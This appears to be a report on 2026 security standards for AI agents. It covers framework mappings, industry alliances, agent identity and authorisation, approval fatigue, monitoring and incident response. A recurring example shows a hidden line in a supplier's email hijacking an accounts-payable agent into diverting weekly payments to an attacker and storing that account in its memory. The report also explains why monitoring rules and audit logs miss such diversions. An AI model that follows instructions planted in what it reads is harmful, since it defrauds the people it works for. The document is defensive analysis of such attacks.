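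| Framework | Covers the objective | Covers part of it | Does not cover it | The alliance's rating of the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

A customer using the matrix could rely on the vendor's AIUC-1 certificate for at most 70 of the 247 objectives, or 28%. Someone would still have to check the other 177. A SOC 2 report could help with many of these, because AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of them, such as physical security and staff vetting, to older standards. The alliance fairly rates the alignment "high" for this reason, but a buyer who saw only the rating would expect AIUC-1 to save as much work as ISO/IEC 42001, which fully covers twice as many objectives.

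The remaining seven objectives that AIUC-1 does not cover are specific to AI, and one of them is a control against prompt injection. AIUC-1 addresses prompt injection through its attack tests, but the comparison doesn't count these as a match for a safeguard. The alliance also runs a certification programme based on its matrix, so it benefits when other frameworks appear to leave gaps.

Crosswalks may be more useful to the people who write standards than to auditors. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps AIUC-1 to the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in both directions and finds eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements. They include agent identity and runtime containment, which are not among the gaps Bregkou names. Each comparison could identify a gap only if its second document covered that topic.

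### New alliances in 2026

Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* criticises "framework sprawl", and there is plenty of evidence for it. One Microsoft toolkit's documentation has separate mapping pages for at least nine frameworks, including two from OWASP. Several industry projects from 2026 promise to bring order, but each also gives security teams another set of documents to read.

Okta, which sells identity software, published a blueprint for agent security in March 2026. Okta (2026) presented its own product, Okta for AI Agents, as a way to implement it. In September the blueprint became the basis of the Blueprint Alliance, whose 12 founders are all vendors and include AWS, Google Cloud, CrowdStrike and Salesforce. Two customers, GE Appliances and World Central Kitchen, take part as advisers.

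THE Journal's *New Industry Alliance to Work Toward Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026) describes the problem the alliance wants to solve. A company may create an agent in one system, authenticate it through another, connect it to tools from several more and monitor it with another product. The alliance's reference architecture covers how to find a company's agents, limit their access, monitor them and respond when something goes wrong. According to Anthony's *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* (2026), it is meant to combine identity signals with runtime controls from different vendors.

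The architecture reuses existing standards where it can, including MCP and a common format for security events. It also reuses two related standards, the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP, which let one product alert another that a login session has become risky. The email filter in the earlier example could use such an alert to have the agent's access cut off. 林 (2026) reports in *AI Agent 安全新標準 跨產業聯盟力推企業通用模型* that the members plan to build and test connections between their products and publish what they learn.

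NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop open-source defences for AI systems and agents. NVIDIA sells AI processors, so it gains when companies feel safe enough to use more agents. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that the group started with 37 partners but no reference architecture or release schedule. At least four of the partners (CrowdStrike, Databricks, Salesforce and ServiceNow) later helped found the Blueprint Alliance. The two groups' subjects also overlap, since NVIDIA's alliance covers agent identity, permissions and guardrails. NVIDIA's alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

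### SAFE and TRACE

On 4 August members of NVIDIA's alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would let companies report incidents confidentially and learn from each other's reports. SAFE could turn these lessons into reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing incidents and other security information second in importance.

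Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A public factual report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would also preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls and permissions.

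Reportable incidents include those in which an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. Whether the supplier's email caused a reportable incident would therefore depend on what the hidden line made the agent do. If the agent forwarded the supplier list to a stranger, the manufacturer, as a member of SAFE, would have to report it. If the agent paid the wrong account, the manufacturer might not have to, because the agent used its own valid access to the bank and revealed no confidential information.

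SAFE's draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", whereas the federal practices of October 2026 exclude actions that an attacker directed from their "control incidents". A leak caused by prompt injection could therefore count under SAFE but not as a control incident, so the two sets of figures would not be comparable.

It is unclear how many companies would report incidents to SAFE, which has no formal safe harbour to protect companies that disclose damaging details about themselves. Its designers modelled it on NASA's aviation reporting system, but US regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies may become more cautious once they have an incident to report.

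TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for proving what an agent ran. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In confidential computing, the processor isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement about which program is running. AMD and Intel sell processors with this feature.

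Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) lists what a TRACE record contains, including the model, the environment it ran in, the type of data involved and the rules that were supposed to apply. An auditor, an insurer and a customer could check the same record without relying on the vendor's word. But the record can't show that the rules were adequate. If the manufacturer's policy let the agent pay any account number printed in an email, the record of the diverted payment would look normal.

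TRACE, a specification that the Linux Foundation accepted on 25 August, combines six existing standards (Linux Foundation, 2026). One of these, SPIFFE, gives programs identities that other programs can verify. NVIDIA's alliance is also using SPIFFE, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

| Project | What it would make common | What it builds on | Latest step |
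|---|---|---|---|
| Appia Foundation | Criteria and evidence for assessing AI | ISO/IEC standards and other frameworks | Formed June 2026 |
| SAFE | Reports of incidents and near misses | NASA's reporting system, as a model | Draft for comment, 4 August 2026 |
| TRACE | Signed records of what an agent ran | SPIFFE and five other standards | Moved to the Linux Foundation, 25 August 2026 |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Open-source defences | SPIFFE, among others | Moved to the Linux Foundation, 2 September 2026 |
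| Blueprint Alliance | An architecture, and alerts between products | MCP, Shared Signals, CAEP and an event format | Formed September 2026, tests planned |

The projects mostly build on existing protocols, so their products may well work together even if the alliances never merge. The Linux Foundation now hosts four of the five, which also helps. Requirements and assessments show less sign of converging. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and a working group have published a draft on confidential computing that covers much of the same ground as TRACE but has its own method for mapping to SP 800-53, SOC 2 and other frameworks.

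### Measured effects and expectations

The available figures mostly measure interest. Users downloaded TRACE's software library nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, according to the Linux Foundation. That is a lot for a new specification, but automated systems often download the same package each time they build a program, so the number of companies using TRACE could be far smaller. In August, SAFE had the backing of more than 120 organisations, but joining an alliance takes little commitment, and some companies joined several.

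Other figures show a need for standards, but not that standards meet it. Decipher cites a Deloitte report from January 2026 in which three-quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but most of those companies did not report a mature model for governing them. Respondents to NIST's request for information who called for common standards were likewise expressing what they hoped for, and some were vendors that would sell products to meet those standards.

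The savings from shared questionnaires and reusable evidence are therefore plausible but still unconfirmed. The vendor of the accounts-payable agent could measure them by publishing its answers to the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire and counting how many customers accept those answers, how many still send their own questions, and how many hours its staff spend on each questionnaire. If each customer would otherwise send 100 questions and only three of the 40 accepted the common questionnaire, the vendor's work would increase, because it would write 320 answers to replace 300.

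### Could standards come too early?

A standard that comes too early can make weak practices hard to change. For example, NIST guidance from 2004 encouraged companies to require a mixture of letters, digits and symbols in passwords, and many companies also forced staff to change their passwords every few months. People responded by adding a new digit to the old password. NIST advised against both practices in 2017, but PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, continued for years to require a new password every 90 days.

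The same thing could easily have happened with agents. In January 2025, a standard requiring every agent to pass AgentDojo's stock attacks would have seemed reasonable. By the middle of that year, leading models could resist such fixed attacks, but attackers who adapted still succeeded, so passing the test would have been very weak evidence that an agent was secure.

One option is to revise the standard often, as AIUC does, which keeps the requirements current but makes crosswalks go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance compared its matrix with AIUC-1's version for the second quarter of 2026, so by December its mapping was probably two revisions behind. Resilient Cyber prefers to keep existing standards and add a layer for agents, which would confine frequent changes to that layer. A third option, which TRACE takes, is to standardise how companies record and report what they do but leave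 the choice of safeguards open. A company can then replace a weak payment policy with a better one and keep the same record format.

Early standards can also favour large vendors. The founders of the Blueprint Alliance are designing an architecture for the kinds of products they sell, and a small competitor may have to fit into it. An OPAQUE executive cites this concern as a reason for handing TRACE to the Linux Foundation, so that "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". SAFE's draft also recommends neutral governance. Neutral governance can stop one company from controlling decisions, but large companies can still afford to send more people to write the drafts.

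Common standards risk favouring large vendors, but small vendors may lose more without them. A start-up with two security staff can answer one questionnaire of 320 questions but not 40 different ones, and it can build one connection to an open alert standard more easily than a separate connection to each large vendor's product. The risk of favouring large vendors is therefore greater for reference architectures than for questionnaires and data formats. A customer that adopts the Blueprint architecture could reduce that risk by specifying the open protocols, rather than the founders' products, in its contracts.

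## What do the standards leave undecided about an agent's permissions?

A customer that specifies open protocols in its contracts can expect products from different vendors to recognise the same agent and the same permissions, but it still has to decide what those permissions are. For example, the protocols can convey that an accounts-payable agent may schedule payments, but the customer must decide whom the agent may pay, up to what amount and with whose approval.

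### Who acted, and for whom?

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Delegation is when one party passes some of its authority to another, as when a clerk asks the agent to pay this week's invoices. The accounting system needs only authentication and authorisation when the clerk pays an invoice herself, but when the agent pays it, the system must also check that the agent is acting for her.

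A hurried project team can lose this information by giving the agent an existing service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that runs on such an account. Two weeks after launch, auditors find orders that exceeded the company's limits and contracts renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system has approved the changes automatically. Nobody has attacked the agent, but it has broad permissions, long-lived credentials and no named person responsible for it.

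The manufacturer could easily make the same mistake. If its agent shared an account with a nightly import program and an old reporting script, the account would have to hold every permission that any of the three needed. The agent would gain the import program's right to change supplier records. If a payment were diverted, the log would show only the shared account, not which of the three had used it.

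Letting the agent use the clerk's own login is no better, because the clerk could be suspected of a payment the agent made, or could blame the agent for a payment she made herself. According to Fisher, people have quickly become used to giving agents their personal and company credentials.

| How the agent logs in | Entry in the payment log | What an investigator still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
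| Shared service account | "Finance service" scheduled the payment | Which program acted, and for whom |
| The clerk's account | The clerk scheduled the payment | Whether the clerk or the agent acted |
| Its own identity, with delegation | The agent scheduled the payment for the clerk | Why the agent chose that bank account |

The third arrangement takes more work, partly because one agent may serve many people at once. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (version 1.0, 20 March 2026) recommends a unique, short-lived identity for each agent.

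### NIST's concept paper and design tenets

The fullest public list of open questions about agents' permissions comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, propose five areas of work:

- identifying agents, so that systems can tell them from people
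- granting rights to agents and enforcing the limits
- linking an agent to the user who delegated the work
- logging each action under the agent's identity
- tracking where prompts and data came from

The last of these is the most relevant to the supplier's email. If the payment tool had data showing that an account number came from an email and not from the supplier's record, it could block the payment or request approval.

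The paper asks many more questions than it answers. It asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie an approval to the person who gave it. It also asks what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources. For example, a clerk might be allowed to see each supplier's prices but not a table comparing them all.

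The paper's three suggested use cases are everyday office work, security analysis and software development. None involves payments, although the paper invites other suggestions. It also leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the first phase would not cover a supplier's own agent that contacted the manufacturer's agent about an unpaid invoice.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November. Galluzzo leads NIST's digital identity programme and co-wrote the paper. Fisher's August blog post draws on these responses and recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the user or system that operates the agent. Fisher also promised a sequel on principles for durable agent design, which Booth and three colleagues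 published on 27 October as the design tenets. The tenets cover the identity management system, the software a company uses to keep track of its agents and their credentials.

By November the centre had also released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but it had not yet issued a draft project description. The centre ultimately plans to publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. The guide could save the manufacturer's IT department a lot of work, but it would not include the manufacturer's payment limit. Booth and colleagues leave each organisation responsible for its own risk assessment.

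### What OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE contribute

The concept paper builds on identity standards that companies already use for people and ordinary software. Three of them would do most of the work in a payment run:

1. The agent host starts the agent. Software that implements SPIFFE checks which program is running and gives it a cryptographic identity.
2. The clerk logs in. OpenID Connect, an authentication protocol, supplies a signed identity token that names her.
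3. An authorisation server issues an access token under OAuth 2.0, for example one that lets the agent schedule payments for the next hour.
4. The agent sends the access token with each payment request, and the payment tool checks the token before it acts.

SPIFFE identifies the agent, OpenID Connect identifies the clerk, and OAuth conveys what the agent may do. MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents, so a manufacturer whose agent reaches its tools through MCP probably already depends on OAuth.

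Many access tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. When an agent carries one between tools and networks, a thief has several chances to copy it. Fisher adds that companies often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short lifetimes and restricting each token to one service both help. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the two agencies finalised guidance in September for federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

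Several extensions could fit these standards better to agents. The table gives their state in August 2026, mostly as Fisher describes it.

| Extension | What it could add in accounts payable | State |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | Ties a token to the agent's cryptographic key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key | Published in 2023 |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) | Limits a token to particular details, such as one amount and one bank account | Published in 2023 |
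| AuthZEN | Gives the payment tool a standard way to ask a separate policy system for a decision | Specification available |
| WIMSE | Extends program identities across several systems | Emerging |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets an application obtain access to another one on the strength of the clerk's company login | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Carries the original request and its limits from one service or agent to the next | In development |
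| FIDO authenticators for agents | Binds an agent's credentials to a particular user, mainly for consumers | Early work |

A published extension such as Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) helps only if both the authorisation server and the payment tool support it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members develop OpenID Connect, warned NIST in March of a gap between what people expect of identity systems and what companies have put in place. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor to demonstrate RAR with its own payment tool.

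### The overlap of three sets of permissions

The accounts-payable agent should have only the permissions that appear in all three of these sets (*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*): what the clerk may do (*U*), what the agent may do for anyone (*A*) and what this week's payment run needs (*T*).

| Action | Clerk (*U*) | Agent (*A*) | This run (*T*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule payment of an invoice due this week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
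| Pay a sister company's invoice that arrived in the same mailbox | No | Yes, for other clerks | Yes, it is due | Refused |
| Update the details of a supplier that has changed banks | Yes, with a colleague's approval | No | Yes | Refused |
| Export the full supplier list | Yes | Yes, for a monthly report | No | Refused |

Each refusal in the table depends on a different set. Without *U*, a junior clerk could use the agent to make payments that she may not make herself. Without *A*, the agent would gain all of her permissions, including those it does not need. *T* limits the damage from a hidden instruction, because an email cannot make the agent export the supplier list during a run that does not need it.

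*U* and *A* change slowly, so a company can write them down in advance, for instance by tailoring the access controls in SP 800-53. *T* is different for every task, and somebody or something has to work it out before the agent reads any untrusted text. If the model works out *T* after reading the supplier's email, the attacker's payment may become part of the task. The agent host could instead take the due invoices and each supplier's recorded bank account from the accounting system.

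### A valid token for a fraudulent payment

The three sets can still overlap on a payment that nobody at the manufacturer wanted. Here the clerk has asked the agent to pay the week's invoices, and the authorisation server has issued a token for scheduling payments. The model reads the hidden line in the supplier's email and requests a payment to the attacker's account. The payment tool then checks the token:

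- The signature is genuine.
- The token has not expired.
- It is meant for this payment tool.
- It belongs to this agent, acting for this clerk.
- It covers the scheduling of payments.

The clerk and the agent are both allowed to schedule payments, and the run requires payments, so every check correctly passes and the tool pays the attacker. OAuth has worked as designed, because it checks whether the agent has the authority to act and cannot check why the agent is acting. DPoP would not help either, since the agent is using its own token with its own key.

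A narrower token would stop this attack. With RAR, the authorisation server could issue a token for one payment of 4,200 dollars to the account on the supplier's record, and the payment tool would reject any other account number. This works only if the account number in the token comes from the record. If the agent fills in the request itself after reading the email, the server may issue a valid token for the attacker's account.

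Even the narrow token would not stop a dishonest supplier whose account is already on record. The supplier could hide an instruction to pay an old invoice again under a new number. The amount would look ordinary and the account would be correct. Catching this payment requires a business check, such as matching each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery. A reader commenting on Fisher's post made the general point that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

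Booth and colleagues asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A stated intent could make logs easier to read but would be weak protection here. If a model has accepted the attacker's instruction, its stated intent would probably be to pay a due invoice.

### Four decisions for the manufacturer

Finance departments already make most of these decisions for their human staff. The wording below is only an example.

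| Decision | Possible rule for accounts payable | How software could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read invoices and schedule payments to accounts on record | Token scopes and limits in the payment tool |
| Payment limit | 5,000 dollars per payment and 60,000 per day without approval | A running total in the payment tool |
| Approver | A finance employee other than the one who gave the agent the task | An approval tied to the exact payment |
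| Passing authority on | Read access only, for the current run, with no further delegation | A narrower token for the second agent |

Questions about an agent's permitted actions can be quite detailed. Tripathi and colleagues describe an internal audit agent that compares invoices with purchase orders. Its owner has to know which classes of invoice each user may inspect, whether the agent can change anything in the accounting system, and whether its final answer reveals confidential supplier information. Two companies could buy the same agent and reasonably answer all of these questions differently.

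An agent's payments need a limit on their daily total as well as on each payment. With only the 5,000-dollar limit on each payment, a hijacked agent could send an attacker 20 payments of 4,900 dollars, or 98,000 dollars in total. The daily limit would stop it after 12 payments, at 58,800 dollars. Whether the company could bear that loss depends on its size and on how quickly its bank can recall a payment, neither of which a standards body can know.

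The approver must have the authority to refuse and enough time to review requests. The company also needs someone to cover for the approver during holidays, or staff will find a way around the rule. Bradshaw also recommends a named sponsor for each agent, who is accountable for the agent's purpose. In a small finance department, the sponsor and the approver might be the same person, but the clerk who starts the payment run should not approve its exceptions.

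The rule for passing on authority is the newest of the four. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, draws on work by Marc Stiegler, who identified aspects of sharing that people rely on in the physical world. For example, a person can choose to pass on just part of a permission, and can take it back. The recipient can pass it on to someone else, or combine permissions from different sources in one request.

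Suppose the accounts-payable agent asks a logistics agent whether goods have arrived. The first agent may read invoices, read delivery records and schedule payments. The second may read delivery records and update stock. Under the method Tripathi and colleagues propose, the second agent would be able only to read delivery records, because that is the only permission both agents have. It would also inherit the first agent's approval requirements and the stricter of the two security profiles.

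If one agent may change bank details and another may make payments, an attacker who directs both could divert money that neither agent could divert alone. The manufacturer should therefore forbid any chain of agents from combining the two permissions. A protocol can transmit this rule, but someone in finance has to notice that the combination is dangerous.

Regulators may not make these decisions either. Joshi and colleagues point out that a footnote in the US banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, though each bank remains responsible for governing these systems.

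### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve every action soon wears that person out, even though it looks like the safest rule. Fisher compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until that person taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can have the same effect without any attacker. The approval is then misleading as evidence, because the log shows that a person accepted responsibility for a payment she never looked at.

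A clerk who spent 30 seconds on each of 3,000 monthly payments would need 25 hours a month, and 30 seconds is too short to phone a supplier. If the rules sent her only 60 unusual payments, such as those above the limit, she could spend five minutes on each and finish in five hours. The other 2,940 would go through without her review, so the payment tool's own checks would have to be good.

Another option is to approve a whole plan at once. According to Fisher, AI developers are working on approved "flight plans" for agents. The clerk might approve a list of 40 payments, with their amounts and accounts, on one screen instead of 40, and the host would reject anything not on the list. But if the agent drew up the list after reading the hostile email, the wrong account could be on it, so the screen should mark every account that differs from the supplier's record.

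Requests for information carry a related risk. A feature of MCP called elicitation lets the agent's side ask the user for further input during a task. This is useful when an invoice is ambiguous, but the agent's side could also ask the clerk for her password, which would let the agent act as her. MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. The manufacturer can reinforce the warning with a rule that staff never type credentials into the agent's window.

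### Permissions that grow over time

An agent's permissions tend to grow because people add them to solve immediate problems and leave them in place because removing them may break something. For example, a finance department might let its agent issue credit notes for two weeks at the end of the financial year, then forget to remove the permission. Months later, a hostile email could make the agent issue credit notes.

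Joshi and colleagues quote a description of how this happens in financial companies: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". One team looks after the model, another the infrastructure and a third the policy, and afterwards none of them can work out who authorised the action.

With an expiry date on every permission, each one lapses unless somebody decides to keep it. The manufacturer could also review its agent's permissions and remove any the agent hasn't used in the past 90 days, unless the sponsor gives a reason to keep them, such as a yearly task. The review should also cover forgotten credentials elsewhere in the company, since Fisher warns that even an agent with strict limits may find them and use them to gain more access.

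### Research on task- and policy-based authorisation

Researchers are building software that runs outside the model and checks each action against a written policy. Joshi and colleagues report that CISA, NSA and allied agencies recommend checking every action instead of checking once when the agent starts. Their own prototype, AgenticRei, intercepts an action and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects. A payment might become "accounts-payable agent, schedule payment, supplier account". A policy engine, not the model, then decides whether to permit the action. If no rule applies or the engine fails, the software blocks the action. This default is sensible for a weekly payment run because a late payment usually costs less than a stolen one.

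The policy language can also express rules that go beyond "allow" and "deny". A rule might permit a large payment on condition that the agent notifies the finance director. A group-wide ban might exempt agents with a credential from one named office. A rule about "unverified accounts" would automatically cover any new account type the company puts in that category.

In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The other evidence is more limited. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the system through example policies, and the prototype only simulates credential checks. They had not yet connected it to the agent software that companies use in production.

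After the software permits an action, it gives the agent any attached duty, such as "notify the finance director", and escalates if the agent fails to carry it out. In accounts payable, the money may be gone by then, so a large payment needs approval beforehand. The audit record contains the names of attributes but not their values, so it could show that the engine considered an account number without showing which one. The manufacturer would have to log the number separately.

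The software that Tripathi and colleagues built is closer to task-specific authorisation because its decisions change as the work proceeds, such as when the remaining budget shrinks. When a company publishes an agent for others to use, the software also freezes the security settings that reviewers approved, which would help prevent permissions from growing unnoticed. In the evaluation, audit records were 98.6% complete, but the agents left about one task in eight unfinished. A finance department would want to know whether the unfinished tasks were risky payments or ordinary invoices that a clerk then had to process.

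Tripathi and colleagues assume that a company has already authenticated its agents and users, so their software would complement OAuth and SPIFFE.

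## What do the standards leave undecided about monitoring and incident response?

An agent with carefully limited permissions may still send money to the wrong account. If the company can't explain how that happened, it can't tell whether it will happen again. Published standards cover how to record an agent's actions and how to respond to incidents in general. They leave each company to decide which events should trigger an alarm and who may stop the agent, and they provide little guidance on what anyone owes people harmed by the agent.

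### Reconstructing the diverted payments

Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads the supplier's email on 2 March, pays the attacker's account and stores the new account number in its memory. It then pays that account every week. On 14 April the supplier phones to ask why its invoices are still unpaid. By then the attacker has received seven payments of 4,200 dollars, or 29,400 dollars in total.

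An investigator needs five kinds of record, which are usually in different places.

| Record | Question it answers | Where it probably is |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What did the model read before it chose the account? | Mail server and agent host |
| Tool call | What exactly did the model ask the payment tool to do? | Agent host |
| Identity | Which agent made the request, and for which clerk? | Authorisation server |
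| Approval | Who approved which amount and account, and what did the screen show? | Approval system |
| Result | Did the money leave, and where did it go? | Accounting system and bank |

A gap in any row can lead to the wrong conclusion. If the input wasn't recorded, the payment looks like the model's mistake, and the company might spend weeks looking for a fault in the agent while the hostile email stays in the mailbox. If the tool call wasn't recorded, nobody can tell whether the model requested the wrong account or the payment tool changed the number.

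The records also have to be linked to one another. A payment run may include hundreds of tool calls within a few minutes, so time alone is not a reliable way to match them to emails. The host should give each run an identifier and attach it to every record from that run.

Memory makes this harder because the agent read the hidden line only once, on 2 March, and took the account number from its memory for the other six payments. An investigator who examined only the latest payment would find no hostile text in the input. The record therefore has to include the memory entries the model read, and each entry should show when the agent wrote it and which email it came from.

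### Three common formats

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for recording what software did and how long it took. It groups the steps of one job into a *trace*. Each step, called a *span*, has a start time, an end time and usually a link to the step that caused it. A payment run could be one trace, with a span for every call to the model or the payment tool. The project has also been developing standard names for details specific to generative AI, such as the model and the tool, but these were unfinished in 2025. The recommended default that year was to leave out the text of prompts and answers, which can be long and confidential. Under that default, the trace would show that the model received some text and then called the payment tool, but not the hidden line.

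The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which AWS, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, is a common vocabulary for security events. It sorts events into classes, such as a login or a call to another program, and defines the names and meanings of the fields in each class. A security team can then put records from the agent host, the authorisation server and the mail server into one database, and use one search to find everything the agent did on 2 March.

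The Shared Signals Framework, the alert standard in the Blueprint Alliance's architecture, has been final since September 2025. Under it, the sender of a warning describes what has changed and the receiver decides how to respond. An identity service that received a warning about the accounts-payable agent could cancel the agent's tokens, ask a clerk to confirm the next payment, or do nothing.

| Format | What it standardises | What the company still decides |
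|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | How to describe the steps of a job and link them | Whether to record the text the model read, and how long to keep it |
| OCSF | The classes and fields of security events | Which events to collect, and which ones should raise an alarm |
| Shared Signals Framework | How products send each other warnings | When to send one, and what the receiver should do |

### Which payments are suspicious?

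Suppose one supplier really has changed banks, and another supplier's email contains the hidden line. In each case the accounts-payable agent, acting for a clerk, sends 4,200 dollars to an account that the company has never paid before. In a common format, the two payments look alike, and every field in both records is correct. OCSF has a severity field, but the product that creates the event fills it in, so two products may rate the same payment differently.

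The manufacturer could raise an alarm for every payment to a new account. If 25 of its 3,000 monthly payments legitimately go to new accounts, it would get 300 false alarms a year. With three successful attacks a year, about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The rule would also catch only the first of the seven diverted payments, because by the second week the attacker's account was no longer new. Products that learn an agent's normal behaviour have the same weakness, because after a month of weekly payments the attacker's account is part of the normal pattern.

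A rule that compares each payment with the supplier's verified record would catch all seven. But a company that can write such an exact rule should have the payment tool use it to block such payments, as discussed earlier. Monitoring is most useful for problems that nobody has managed to write a rule for, which are also the hardest to define in a standard.

Checking a random sample of payments by hand can easily miss diverted ones. If each weekly run has about 700 payments, one of them diverted, an employee might check 20 after each run. Over seven weeks, the chance of catching at least one of the seven diverted payments would be 1 − (680/700)^7, or about 18%.

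### What SP 800-61r3 covers

NIST finalised the third revision of its incident response guide, SP 800-61, in April 2025. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), as the guide is titled, explains that the details of responding to incidents now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for a single static document. It therefore gives recommendations under the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework and leaves the procedures to other sources. The guide rates every outcome under detecting, responding and recovering as "high" priority, so the ratings won't help a small security team decide which of these to work on first.

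Nelson and colleagues use the definition of an incident in US federal law. It covers anything that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, as well as violations, or imminent threats of violations, of the law or of security policies. They give the example of an attacker who takes over user accounts with phishing emails and uses them for financial fraud. The diverted payments are similar enough to this example to count as an incident.

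A hostile email that the agent ignored is harder to classify. It might be an imminent threat, or only what Nelson and colleagues call an adverse event, which needs more analysis before anyone declares an incident. In the earlier example of 20 hostile emails, three of which worked, the manufacturer could report 20 incidents or three. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to apply defined criteria but don't supply any.

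### Detecting and containing the attack

In this case the supplier's phone call reveals the attack. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report possible incidents and taking their reports seriously. But a supplier with an unpaid invoice will call the accounts department, where a clerk may treat the call as a routine complaint about a late payment. It would help to require clerks to tell the security team the same day when a supplier says an invoice is unpaid but the system shows it as paid.

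The next step is containment, which means keeping the incident from spreading. Switching off the agent does not stop payments it has already scheduled, which will still go out unless somebody cancels them in the accounting system or at the bank. Shutting down the host may also delete the agent's working data before anyone has copied it. While the agent is off, staff still have to pay the invoices. If a clerk needs three minutes to enter each payment by hand, 3,000 payments a month take 150 hours, roughly a full-time job.

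The manufacturer could instead withdraw only the agent's permission to make payments and let it keep reading and sorting invoices. The manufacturer should also stop the agent from writing to its memory, so that the evidence doesn't change. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends preparing a decision tree for containment that shows what the company can isolate without disrupting production, and what it stands to lose by doing nothing. Saul also recommends listing the identities and keys that AI systems use, mapping where their data goes and documenting how they fail. AWS sells services to companies that run AI systems, but none of this advice requires buying anything.

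Nelson and colleagues also advise setting criteria for containment in advance, including how long each measure should last, and naming the roles with authority to disconnect systems. If an agent works at night, for example, the company would decide whether an employee on call may stop the payment run without first contacting the finance director. The payment tool could also suspend the agent automatically after two attempts to pay an unverified account, but an attacker could then stop the company's payments by sending two hostile emails.

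Companies sometimes delay containment to watch the attacker and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous and say the legal department should consider it first. Watching this attacker would let more money leave, unless the manufacturer moved the agent to a copy of the system where payments had no effect.

### Gathering evidence from a model

Nelson and colleagues ask investigators to establish the sequence of events and the root cause. With ordinary software, an investigator can often confirm a theory by feeding the program the same input and seeing it fail again, but an agent may behave differently each time. If the hidden line works 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that 20 replays will all fail to reproduce the payment (0.9^20). If it works 2% of the time, that chance is 67%. An investigator who stopped after 20 attempts might wrongly conclude that the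 email did not cause the payment.

The replay also has to use the same model version, instructions, tools and memory as on 2 March. Nelson and colleagues advise companies to consider the cost of the hardware and software needed to read evidence later when they decide what to keep. A company that uses a hosted model may be unable to keep that software at any price, because the developer can change or withdraw the model. The manufacturer may then have to rely on the original records, which is another reason to store a full copy of what the model read.

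If asked why it paid the new account, the agent will produce a plausible answer, but that answer is new text, not a record of what happened in March. At best, it can help investigators decide where to look.

The root cause is also open to argument. Nelson and colleagues describe eradication as removing an incident's effects and, if necessary, fixing every weakness the attacker exploited. The manufacturer can't fully fix the agent's weakness to prompt injection, but it can fix the weakness in its own design that let the agent pay an unverified account. If the incident report named "model error" as the root cause, the company would probably wait for a better model.

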